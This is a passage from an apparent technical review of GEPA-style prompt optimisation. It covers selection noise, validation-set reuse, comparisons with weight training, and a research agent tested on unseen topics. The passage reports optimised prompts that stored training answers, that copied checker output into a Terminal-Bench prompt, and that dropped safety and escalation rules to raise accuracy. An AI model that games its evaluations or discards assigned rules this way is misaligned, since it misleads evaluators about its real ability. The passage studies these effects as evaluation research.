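The derivation treats the candidates as k independent draws with the same true quality. Real candidates are rewrites of one another, and an optimiser compares them all with the same seed score. If the seed happened to do badly on these tasks, every candidate looks better, and picking the best one does not add to that part of the error. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions four versions at a time, variation specific to each candidate made up 44 to 60 percent of the variance. The selection noise would therefore be roughly a quarter to a third smaller than if the candidates were independent.

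Candidates also differ in true quality. Let s be the standard deviation of their true effects and e the standard deviation of the noise specific to each one. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the other candidates is

s² / (s² + e²)

If true effects vary by 2 points and noise varies by 4, a fifth of the lead is real. Hu and Tang found that with 16 validation tasks, the real share ranged from 1 to 51 percent across their settings.

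Most rewrites are also harmful. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39 percent of further rewrites in Hu and Tang's main experiments improved on the version they started from. Acceptance is therefore misleading even with one candidate, where the formula gives zero noise. A rewrite whose true effect is one standard error below zero still outscores the current prompt about 16 percent of the time. When it does, its measured gain exceeds its true effect by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

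Hu and Tang also ran GEPA itself, with Qwen3.5-4B as the target and the larger Qwen3.8-27B as the reflection model. TREC and Banking77 are benchmarks for sorting questions into categories. The table compares the gains GEPA measured on 16 validation tasks with the gains on 600 held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | Gain on validation tasks (points) | Gain on held-out tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
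| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation tasks, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made the reported gain more accurate but did not lead GEPA to better prompts, probably because it used rollouts that could have gone to more search. This fits Zhou and Cheng's finding that a search can do well with very little validation. These results do not cast doubt on the scores Agrawal and colleagues published, which come from separate test sets.

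### Reusing the validation set

Later candidates also depend on earlier results. GEPA's ninth candidate descends from parents that survived because they scored well on the validation tasks, partly by luck. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, in which each new question depends on the results of earlier analyses of the same data. The founding work is *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

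For k questions fixed in advance, the error on a sample of size n grows only as √(log k / n). *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that when the questions are adaptive, simple averages may in the worst case need a sample that grows in proportion to k, which is no better than using fresh data for every question.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much using the same data to build and test a classifier can inflate its score. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier and tested it on the holdout set. The classifier scored over 63 percent,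 although its true accuracy was 50 percent because the labels were random.

The proposed remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout data. The Thresholdout program compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. This prevented the false result in the coin-toss experiment. GEPA's validation sets are much smaller, so the noise that Thresholdout needs would probably hide the differences between prompts.

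The same idea explains why the type of feedback matters. *VERSE* (2026), which concerns optimising the program around an agent, gives a bound on how far the validation score of the chosen version can exceed its true score on average:

√( (log |F| + log(T + 1)) / 2m )

Here m is the number of validation tasks, T the number of rounds and |F| the number of different feedback sequences the optimiser could receive. With 100 tasks and nine rounds, the bound is about 11 points if the optimiser gets no feedback until the end, 21 if it learns only whether each version improved, and 47 if it sees the average score each time. GEPA's Pareto selection uses the result on every task, which makes the bound useless. But its reflection model never reads the validation tasks, so it has no direct way to write their answers into a prompt.

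These bounds describe the worst case. For a run on SST-5, a benchmark of sentiment in film reviews, Acharya and colleagues calculated a margin of 10.3 points if the optimiser had fixed about 1,000 candidates in advance. A valid guarantee for their adaptive search required more than 24 points. In a similar experiment, the search gained 5.9 points on validation but only 0.1 on the test, so the overstatement was smaller than the bounds but still accounted for almost all of the gain. Where GEPA heavily overstated its gain, Hu and Tang measured an overstatement of 1.1 to 1.9 times what their model of selection predicted. Reuse seems to make the overstatement moderately larger than the simple formula predicts, but far smaller than the bounds allow.

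The practical answer is still to use a held-out test, because its score needs no correction for the number of candidates the optimiser tried. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on just 64 unused tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But a developer who tries five optimisers and publishes the best of their five test scores is using the test set as another validation set.

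Even a clean test score can be used to support a claim it doesn't establish. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the winning prompt's score from the average score the same tuning procedure would achieve over repeated runs, using whatever prompt each run returned. A safety evaluator who wants a lower bound on a model's ability needs only one prompt that works on fresh tasks. But a claim that GEPA adds ten points is about the procedure, so one successful run is weak evidence for it.

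### Tests that separate the three explanations

A reliable held-out gain rules out luck, but it could still come from a latent capability, added knowledge or a quirk. We should expect different results under each explanation when the experimenter changes the topics, the target model, the facts in the prompt or the judge. The table groups quirks by where they lie because each kind fails under a different change.

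| Source of the gain | New topics | Another target model | Facts removed from the prompt | Different judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | Remains | Remains if that model has the same unused ability | Remains | Remains |
| Added knowledge | Remains only where the facts apply | Remains if that model lacks the facts and can use them | Shrinks | Remains |
| Quirk of the test | Shrinks outside the benchmark | Usually remains | Usually remains | Remains if the answer key is the same |
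| Quirk of the judge | Usually remains | Usually remains | Usually remains | Shrinks |
| Quirk of the target model | Remains | Shrinks | Remains | Remains |

New topics must come from outside the benchmark's usual range, since ordinary held-out tasks did not expose the false rule in Melcer and colleagues' study that the puzzles always have definite answers. One safeguard is to use tasks created after the search, as *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) does before accepting a result. If the gain disappears on new topics, the prompt may have contained facts about the old ones or fitted a pattern in the benchmark. To tell which, the experimenter also needs to test the prompt with those facts removed.

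To test whether facts in the optimised prompt raised the score, the experimenter deletes every factual statement, keeps the procedures and format rules, and runs the agent again. Adding only the facts to the seed prompt is a useful second test. Agrawal and colleagues' chip-programming experiment came close to this second test, since one of its agents had the manuals but not GEPA's instructions. A lower score after deletion does not prove that the model lacked the facts, because the prompt may have helped it recall them. Asking the model for the facts separately would help to settle this. The experimenter must also check that the deleted statements were true, because a statement such as "the puzzles always have definite answers" can look like a fact without being one, and removing it would still lower the score.

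PaLM 2-L's score with Promptbreeder's "SOLUTION" prompt is a lower bound on PaLM 2-L's ability, even if the prompt does nothing for another model. Success on another model would not show whether the prompt drew out an ability that model already had, because a prompt full of useful facts should help any model that lacks them.

When a language model does the grading, the easiest test is to change the judge, since the experimenter can regrade saved answers without running the agent again. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites evidence that scores can change even when only the judge is different, and that a judge gives higher marks to a model whose mistakes resemble its own. The second judge should therefore come from a different model family.

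A fixed scoring rule can have the same problem. Acharya and colleagues added business and safety rules to a prompt for SST-5, including one to escalate any review that mentioned "film" or "movie" instead of classifying it. Obeying that rule lowered accuracy, which was all the optimiser rewarded. Searches that could edit the rules produced prompts that scored about 10 points higher on accuracy than those from a search that could not, but about 17 points lower when the score also counted obedience to the rules.

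## The original GEPA experiments

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks with two target models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA raised the average score of both models, and on Qwen3 8B it beat a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. But the gains were very uneven, and the win over reinforcement learning depends on how well the researchers trained the model they compared against. They also tried GEPA on chip programs, moved prompts from one model to another, and ran the search in reverse to find text that lowers a model's score.

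### Benchmarks and budgets

Four of the benchmarks use agents with more than one prompt. The HotpotQA agent is the one described earlier. The HoVer agent has almost the same design but must find every Wikipedia article needed to check a claim. The IFBench agent writes an answer and then rewrites it to meet the constraints. The PUPA agent removes personal details from a user's request, sends the request to an outside model and turns the reply into an answer. AIME and LiveBench-Math (mathematics questions from a regularly updated benchmark) each use a single prompt that asks the model to reason before it answers.

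| Benchmark | Prompts to optimise | Training tasks | Validation tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| HoVer | 4 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| IFBench | 2 | 150 | 300 | 294 |
| PUPA | 2 | 111 | 111 | 221 |
| AIME | 1 | 45 | 45 | 30, each attempted 5 times |
| LiveBench-Math | 1 | about 123 | about 123 | about 123 |

The IFBench test requires the most transfer. None of its 58 kinds of constraint occur in the training or validation tasks, so a prompt that only lists ways to satisfy familiar constraints won't help.

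To keep the comparison with MIPROv2 fair, Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 first, counted its rollouts on each benchmark and gave GEPA the same number to within about 10 percent. The two optimisers still had different information, because GEPA uses written feedback and MIPROv2 uses only scores. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the researchers made a more closely matched comparison by also running TextGrad and Trace, another optimiser that uses written feedback, with GEPA's feedback functions and the same budget. Neither could take separate feedback for each module, so the researchers supplied it in another format.

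### Training the weights with GRPO

The reinforcement-learning baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It has the model attempt the same task several times, then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on each attempt's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. If the model gets 3 of 12 attempts right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 12 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

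On each of the four benchmarks with multi-prompt agents, Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO for 500 training steps, with 12 attempts at each of 4 tasks per step, for a total of 24,000 rollouts. They checked the model on the validation set every 20 steps to keep the best version. For single-prompt systems they used different settings, including 16 attempts at each task. They ran GRPO only on Qwen3 8B, whose weights are public. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-4.1 Mini, which is one practical reason to optimise prompts.

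### The scores

The table gives test scores rounded to the nearest point, with the averages unrounded.

| Benchmark | Qwen: seed | Qwen: MIPROv2 | Qwen: GRPO | Qwen: GEPA | GPT: seed | GPT: MIPROv2 | GPT: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42 | 55 | 43 | 62 | 38 | 58 | 69 |
| HoVer | 35 | 47 | 39 | 52 | 46 | 48 | 52 |
| IFBench | 37 | 36 | 36 | 39 | 48 | 49 | 53 |
| PUPA | 81 | 82 | 87 | 92 | 79 | 83 | 94 |
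| AIME | 27 | 20 | 38 | 32 | 49 | 51 | 59 |
| LiveBench-Math | 49 | 47 | 51 | 52 | 58 | 62 | 64 |
| Average | 45.23 | 47.84 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 53.03 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every benchmark with both models. Its prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter, since MIPROv2 prompts are mostly worked examples. On GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad averaged 59.1 and Trace 56.3. Both also use written feedback, so that alone doesn't explain GEPA's lead.

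HotpotQA accounts for more than a third of GEPA's total gain on Qwen3 8B and about two fifths on GPT-4.1 Mini. This is the benchmark with the uninformative one-line seed prompt, so a developer with a careful prompt would probably have started from a higher score and gained less. A careful seed prompt has less room to improve scores on the maths benchmarks, because a competition problem already states what the model has to do. GEPA's gains on those benchmarks were 3 to 5 points on Qwen3 8B.

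Scores with the seed prompts are also a poor guide to which model is better. On HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B started 4 points ahead of GPT-4.1 Mini, a difference small enough to be chance, but was 7 points behind after GEPA.

AIME is the one benchmark where GRPO beat GEPA, by 38 to 32. The test has only 30 problems, and running each one five times averages out some of the randomness in the model's answers but adds no new problems. The six-point gap is 9 of the 150 attempts, or slightly less than two problems. With so few problems, the standard error of a single score could be as high as 8 or 9 points, depending on how consistently the model solves or fails each one. GRPO's win is therefore weak evidence that weight training suits mathematics better, and GEPA's 5-point gain over the seed prompt is even weaker evidence of a real improvement.

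The differences on HotpotQA and HoVer are much more secure. GEPA led GRPO by 19 points on HotpotQA and almost 14 on HoVer, and each difference has a standard error of about 4 points. These standard errors reflect only the random sampling of test tasks. Agrawal and colleagues report one score for each setting and do not measure how much the scores would vary if they ran the optimisers again.

Some results suggest that this variation is large. With Qwen3 8B, the version of GEPA that merges candidates scored 28.23 on IFBench, below the seed prompt's 36.90 and more than 10 points below GEPA without merging. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging produced the highest IFBench score of any method, 55.95. The researchers attribute the difference to the timing of the merges, but the benchmark may also contribute, because the optimiser selects prompts by their scores on familiar constraints and the test uses unfamiliar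 ones. With Qwen3 8B, the unaltered seed prompt also outscored MIPROv2 and GRPO on IFBench.

### Why the lead over GRPO shrank

In the first version of the paper, GEPA led GRPO by an average of 10 points across four benchmarks. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, the average lead is 6 points across six benchmarks. The four original results did not change. The researchers added AIME, where GEPA trailed by 6 points, and LiveBench-Math, where it led by about 1.

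| Benchmark (Qwen3 8B) | GEPA's lead over GRPO (points) |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 19.0 |
| HoVer | 13.7 |
| PUPA | 5.2 |
| IFBench | 2.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 1 |
| AIME | −6.0 |

An average over so few benchmarks depends mostly on which ones the researchers chose. If they had added two more document-search tasks instead, the lead would probably have grown. Both of GEPA's large wins in the table come from multi-step search agents with very short seed prompts, and I put more weight on that pattern than on either average.

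### "35 times fewer rollouts"

According to the paper's abstract, GEPA beats GRPO with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The figure comes from dividing GRPO's 24,000 rollouts by the number GEPA had used when it found its best prompt.

| Benchmark | GEPA's rollouts | Of these, on training tasks | 24,000 divided by GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 678 | 79 | 35 |
| PUPA | 2,157 | 269 | 11 |
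| HotpotQA | 6,438 | 737 | 3.7 |
| HoVer | 6,858 | 558 | 3.5 |

GRPO used less than four times as many rollouts as GEPA on the two benchmarks where GEPA won by a wide margin. The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA led by 2.7 points and a single score has a standard error of up to 2.8. The seed prompt, which needed no rollouts, also scored about a point higher than GRPO on IFBench, so the ratio there is weak evidence of how fast GEPA learns.

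Roughly nine tenths of GEPA's rollouts go to validation, because GEPA runs every accepted rewrite on the whole validation set. On HotpotQA, 5,701 of the 6,438 rollouts were on validation tasks, which is 19 passes over the 300 tasks, one for the seed and 18 for accepted rewrites. On IFBench, there were only enough rollouts for two passes, so the best prompt must have been the first rewrite GEPA accepted.

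GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts if we count only those on the training tasks, from which the reflection model learns. Agrawal and colleagues suggest validating on fewer tasks to save more rollouts, an idea that Zhou and Cheng's method later took further.

The comparison is unfair to both methods. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts exclude its 25 validation checks, which would have added about 7,500 rollouts on HotpotQA if each covered the full validation set. But 24,000 is also the length of the whole run, and GRPO may have reached its best version long before the end. Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after 306 to 1,179 rollouts, which gives a ratio as high as 78, but this ratio also uses GRPO's full 24,000 rollouts rather than the number it took to reach that score.

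Both methods have expenses besides rollouts. GEPA calls a reflection model, though only 17 to 90 times per run on Qwen3 8B, and GRPO needs GPUs that can train the model as well as run it. The GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total for all six benchmarks. For a developer with a modest budget, that low cost is a stronger argument for GEPA than its use of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

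### Testing the selection rule

Agrawal and colleagues tested Pareto selection, the most distinctive part of GEPA's search, by replacing it with two simpler rules. They used Qwen3 8B on the four benchmarks with multi-prompt agents, where the seed prompts average 48.85.

| How GEPA picks the next parent | Average gain over the seed (points) |
|---|---|
| Pareto selection | +12.44 |
| Greedy: always the best candidate so far | +6.05 |
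| Beam search: the top four candidates | +5.11 |

Greedy selection still achieved about half the gain, so reflection on traces helps considerably even without a clever choice of parent. Pareto selection beat greedy selection on all four benchmarks, by 4 points on HotpotQA, about 7 on HoVer, 6 on PUPA and 8 on IFBench. Because the lead was consistent, sampling error in the test sets is unlikely to explain it.

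The comparison of selection strategies used one run per benchmark, so it can't rule out luck. A greedy run that happens to find a good first rewrite may do much better than one that gets stuck, and a single run can't show how often each happens. Zhou and Cheng's results with randomly chosen parents also suggest that the benefit may come more from variety among the parents than from the frontier itself. Beam search is evidence against this explanation, because it keeps four parents and did no better than greedy selection, but the top four candidates may all be closely related.

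### Was GRPO a strong baseline?

GRPO raised the HotpotQA score by only 1 point in 24,000 rollouts. Either reinforcement learning works poorly on this kind of task or this training run was weak.

Several features of the set-up suggest a weak run. For the multi-prompt agents, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They had at most 150 training tasks, so each HotpotQA task came up about 13 times. They tried several values by hand for the learning rate and two other settings. They also describe accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the run, the weights changed only 25 times, which would be very little training.

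Agrawal and colleagues checked whether LoRA explained GEPA's lead over GRPO. They reduced HoVer to a two-search task with a single prompt and trained all of the model's weights with GRPO, using different training software. GEPA's lead was about the same size as before. This is useful evidence against LoRA as the explanation, but it covers only one simplified benchmark and one small model.

Another difficulty is that the two methods learn from different information. On HotpotQA, GRPO receives only a score for each attempt and starts from the same uninformative seed prompt as GEPA. It would have to discover through trial and error that the second query should look for something new, while GEPA's reflection model can infer this from the list of missing documents. This is an advantage of learning through language, but it means the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing prompts rather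 than weights. The researchers also did not run GRPO from a well-written prompt.

### Longer training and larger models

Later experiments with more weight training have reversed the result. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026), with Agrawal as one of its three lead researchers, again compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B. It states that prompt optimisation alone typically cannot match the gains from updating weights. The tasks included CodeIO, which involves predicting a program's output, and a harder version of HoVer.

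| Qwen3 8B, held-out accuracy (%) | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and weights | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Each step of reinforcement learning used 256 rollouts, and the CodeIO figures come from step 1,100, after about 280,000 rollouts. That is nearly 12 times as many as GRPO had in the original experiments. The simplest way to reconcile the two papers is that GEPA does better than weight training with few rollouts but worse with many. The CodeIO results also make it more likely that the original GRPO runs were too short, or too weakly tuned, to show what the method could do.

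In the fourth row, starting from an optimised prompt made no difference in the end, and Tiwari and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning eventually teaches the model the same task knowledge that GEPA's prompts contain. The alternating method, in which GEPA rewrites the prompts every six training steps to suit the changing weights, scored 2 to 3 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. The reflection model was GPT-5.2, which is much stronger than the target model, Qwen3 8B, so some of GEPA's contribution here may have come from GPT-5.2 rather than from Qwen3 8B itself.

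The HoVer-hard column shows that a safety evaluator who only optimises prompts can underestimate what a model could do after training. The model solved 10 percent of the tasks with GEPA, and someone able to train the same model could raise that to 20 percent. This doesn't show that the additional ability was latent, because hundreds of thousands of rollouts may have taught the model something new.

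Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, used far larger models. Their prompt search resembles GEPA but scores candidate prompts on training tasks only. With DeepSeek-v3.1 (671 billion parameters), prompt search beat reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 and on a harder set of competition problems, but did slightly worse on a third test. On document search with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it scored 34.0 percent, against 44.2 for reinforcement learning. Doing both at once gave the best result on all four tests, including 60.6 percent on AIME 2025, against 56.3 for reinforcement learning alone.

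This reverses the original pattern, in which prompts did best on search and GRPO won only in mathematics. The search test has 64 questions and AIME has 30 problems, so chance could explain some of the reversal. Model size may also matter. Zhang and colleagues' evolved prompts contain advice, such as when to use a particular theorem about sums, that helps only a model able to apply it. Similarly, the target in Tiwari and colleagues' maths experiment was a specially trained model that followed instructions poorly, and almost all of its gain came from updating its weights.

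*P^2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from this line of work that prompts can uncover latent ability. It uses GEPA to address the weakness of GRPO described above, that a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails.

1. The model attempts each training problem six times. A problem counts as hard if at most one attempt succeeds.
2. GEPA searches for prompts that help the model to solve the hard problems.
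3. The model attempts the hard problems again with these prompts, and some attempts succeed.
4. GRPO trains the model on those attempts as if it had seen only the problem, without the added prompt. The finished model therefore needs no special prompt.

With Qwen3 4B and 5,000 training problems, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 63.0 percent, against 54.8 for ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO reached only 54.9 when given the same total number of rollouts. On AIME 2025, the score was 40.0, against 29.0 for ordinary GRPO.

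In this version the reflection model was Qwen3 4B itself, before training. No stronger model supplied advice, so the successful attempts in step 3 must have drawn on the small model's existing knowledge and on feedback about its errors. When Lu and colleagues used the much larger Kimi-K2 for reflection instead, the average was lower, at 58.5. GEPA had access to the training problems and to whether each answer was right, so its prompts could have contained hints about particular problems. Those hints would not have helped on the six test benchmarks, because the finished model was tested without GEPA's prompts.

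## A research agent tested on unseen topics

The original GEPA experiments drew training and test tasks from the same benchmarks, so facts written into a prompt could help whenever a subject recurred. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* by running GEPA on an agent that writes research reports, then testing the result on 500 tasks from 254 news topics that were not used in the search. The agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.079 on these tasks and by 0.202 on the validation tasks. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of answers to training questions.

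### The agent and its reward

A deep-research agent answers a question by searching many documents and writing a report with citations. This one has two system prompts, one for an orchestrator that directs the work and one for a researcher that runs the searches. The target model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the reflection model GPT-5.5. The agent searched a frozen collection of news pages instead of the live web. GEPA had 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and a budget of 240 rollouts. The training, validation and test sets had no topics in common.

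The study focuses on citations because research agents are bad at them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations of 14 models. GPT-5.4's links always worked, and 93.7 percent of them led to a relevant page, but the page supported the specific claim only 47.7 percent of the time. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which allowed more searching, reduced the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 percent.

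Lumer and colleagues score each report as follows:

reward = gate × (0.25 · links + 0.30 · relevance + 0.30 · support + 0.15 · numbering)

The gate is 1 if the report contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A program decides most cases by matching text, and a language model decides only the near misses. The next three terms average, over all the report's citations, whether the link leads to a page in the collection, whether that page is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. Language models judge relevance and support. The last term rewards citations that run in order and match the list of sources.

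Suppose a report gives the right answer and has ten citations. All ten links work, eight of the cited pages are relevant, five support their claims and the numbering is perfect. The reward is 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.79. The same report would score 0 if its answer were wrong. An agent could still raise its average by leaving out claims that are hard to support. The reports stayed about as long as before, which is slight evidence that this didn't happen, though Lumer and colleagues measured length on only six questions per prompt.

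### The gain on new topics

Lumer and colleagues ran the whole search three times with different random seeds and tested each winning prompt on 500 tasks.

| Run | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on new topics | 95% interval for new topics | Validation gain minus new-topic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 | 0.03 |

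Most of the analysis concerns run 1, which had the smallest gain on new topics. Its prompt raised the average from 0.702 to 0.781, doing better than the seed prompt on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66.

The intervals in the table apply to three particular prompts, rather than to the procedure that produced them. The procedure's average gain over the three runs is 0.107, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.04 to 0.17, which is wide because there are so few runs. The interval still excludes zero, and the result is better evidence than the single runs in the original GEPA experiments.

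The next table divides the gain from run 1 into its parts, using 200 of the 500 tasks.

| Part of the reward | Seed prompt | Winning prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (gate) | 0.895 | 0.925 | +0.030 |
| Working links | 0.827 | 0.913 | +0.086 |
| Relevant pages | 0.804 | 0.898 | +0.094 |
| Supported claims | 0.527 | 0.622 | +0.095 |
| Numbering | 1.000 | 0.998 | −0.002 |

Most of the improvement is in the citations, and it is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can cite more carefully than it did under the seed prompt. There is almost no evidence that the model can answer more questions, because the winning prompt gained 12 correct answers and lost 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Lumer and colleagues trace the losses to a rule that the report must open with its answer, which sometimes led the agent to commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

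The other useful rules require the agent to attach one citation to one claim, to check that the page's main content supports that claim, and to cite only addresses from the collection. The address rule is particularly suited to this test because the scorer counts a link as working only if the page is in the frozen collection. Checking the page against the claim should help any research agent. Even with these rules, 59 of the 200 reports scored below 0.5 for supported claims, usually because the cited page was on the right subject but didn't contain the fact.

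### The answer key

GEPA accepted six rewrites in run 1, and the fourth won. The winning rewrite has sections headed "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints", which pair training questions with their answers and the addresses of sources. One entry gives the number of languages for a model, and another gives the date of a central bank's policy. These sections make up 52 percent of the words in the orchestrator's prompt and 39 percent in the researcher's. They were already present in the first rewrite GEPA accepted.

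Other studies show the same problem. The AIME prompt described earlier contained the answer to a training problem. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that grew from 5 lines to 195. The additions included lessons named after individual tasks, with exact file paths and the output text that the checker tests for. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "prompt distributional overfitting", meaning that prompts grow longer and accumulate narrow rules from particular examples. Their optimiser discourages such rules, and they report accuracy gains of up to 11.8 percent over TextGrad on tasks unlike the training data.

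Lu and colleagues argue that GEPA should discard a prompt that only stores training answers, because it won't score better on the validation tasks. That is true of a prompt that contains nothing else, but here the answers arrived in the same rewrites as the citation rules, and GEPA accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole. GEPA's minibatch test may even favour stored answers, because it runs the new prompt on the training tasks that the reflection model has just read.

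Lumer and colleagues ran the seed prompt and the winning prompt on the 24 training questions to find out whether the key raised the score. They also wrote 96 new questions on the training topics. The key covered only some of those topics.

| Questions | Number | Seed prompt | Winning prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, topics in the key | 12 | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.089 |
| Training questions, other topics | 12 | 0.783 | 0.874 | 0.090 |
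| New questions, topics in the key | 48 | 0.559 | 0.630 | 0.071 |
| New questions, other training topics | 48 | 0.627 | 0.781 | 0.154 |

Across all 24 training questions, the gain was 0.090, close to the 0.079 on unseen topics and much less than the 0.202 on validation. The prompt helped no more on the topics in the key than on the others. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the key does not increase reward even on the questions it contains.

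These numbers are too imprecise to support that conclusion on their own. The standard deviation of the gain on a single task, estimated from the 500 test tasks, is about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a margin of about ±0.13. The true gain on the training questions could therefore be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.22, which includes 0.202. The margin is about ±0.18 for the rows with 12 questions. The gap between 0.071 and 0.154 on the new questions could also be due to chance, although Lumer and colleagues take it as a sign that the key slightly harms the agent.

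The number of correct answers is more informative. The agent got 22 of the 24 training questions right with either prompt, so a perfect answer key could have added at most two. The agent could find nearly everything in the key by searching, and some entries didn't match the benchmark's answers. A key might help much more if the agent had no search tool or faced harder questions. Lumer and colleagues expect more memorisation in narrow fields where the same names and facts recur. A stored answer in such a field would keep scoring well until the fact changed.

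### Why the validation gain was too high

Across the candidates in run 1, the share of memorised text and the validation score rose together, with a correlation of 0.83. Lumer and colleagues nevertheless attribute the difference between the validation gain and the gain on new topics to selection noise, since GEPA chose the best of several candidates on 24 tasks with a noisy judge. They give two reasons for rejecting the explanation that the key inflated the validation score. If the key had produced the validation gain of 0.202, the training questions should have gained about as much, but they gained only 0.090. The difference between the validation gain and the gain on new topics also varied about fivefold between runs, which they would not expect if it measured a stable effect of memorisation.

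The conclusion is probably right, but the experiment's design supports it better than either argument does. No validation task shares a topic with the training tasks, so a list of training answers could not directly help with the validation questions. The fivefold variation is weak evidence, because each run produced a different prompt, possibly with a different amount of memorised text.

Luck could also explain most of the difference. With a standard deviation of 0.32 and 24 tasks, one candidate's gain has a standard error of 0.065. By the earlier selection-noise calculation, the luckiest of six independent candidates with no real advantage would appear to gain about 0.08, while the average overstatement across the three runs was 0.106.

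Most of the excess appears to come from three questions. The number of correct answers on the validation tasks rose from 21 of 24 to all 24. A wrong answer scores zero regardless of its citations, so three more correct answers add about 0.1 to the average. The three citation measures improved by 0.09 to 0.12 on the validation tasks, only slightly more than on new topics.

A program checks most answers by matching text, so the noisy judge probably matters less here than the small number of tasks and the agent's variation between attempts. Hu and Tang found even larger errors with fixed scoring rules and no judge. When they started GEPA from a prompt it had already optimised and gave it 16 validation tasks, it reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

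### Itemised feedback or a single number

In the main experiment, the feedback function gave the reflection model the result for each part of the reward, such as a failed link or a page that did not support a claim. Lumer and colleagues repeated the search with other kinds of feedback, keeping the tasks, models and budget the same. They ran each version twice and scored all the winning prompts the same way on 120 tasks with new topics.

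| Feedback during the search | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised, fine scores | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Itemised, coarse scores | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Itemised, fine scores, judged three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| A single number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

They conclude that the gain carries over to new topics because the feedback is itemised. This is plausible, since a reward of 0.6 doesn't show whether the links, the relevance or the support fell short.

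The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. In one of the two runs with single-number feedback, GEPA accepted no rewrite, so the gain was zero. The average of −0.021 therefore comes entirely from the other run, which must have lost about 0.04. On 120 tasks the standard error is about 0.03, so even that loss may be chance. GEPA failed to improve the agent in both attempts with single-number feedback, but this doesn't establish that such feedback makes agents worse. The three versions with itemised feedback all improved the agent, over six runs in total, which makes the contrast less likely to be due to chance.

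Judging each report three times did not increase the gain on new topics, but it made the two runs more alike. Validation overstated the gain by 0.071 with coarse scores, 0.061 with a single number and 0.043 with fine itemised scores, which Lumer and colleagues take as evidence that weak scorers lead to more gaming. With two runs and 24 validation tasks, differences of that size could easily be noise.

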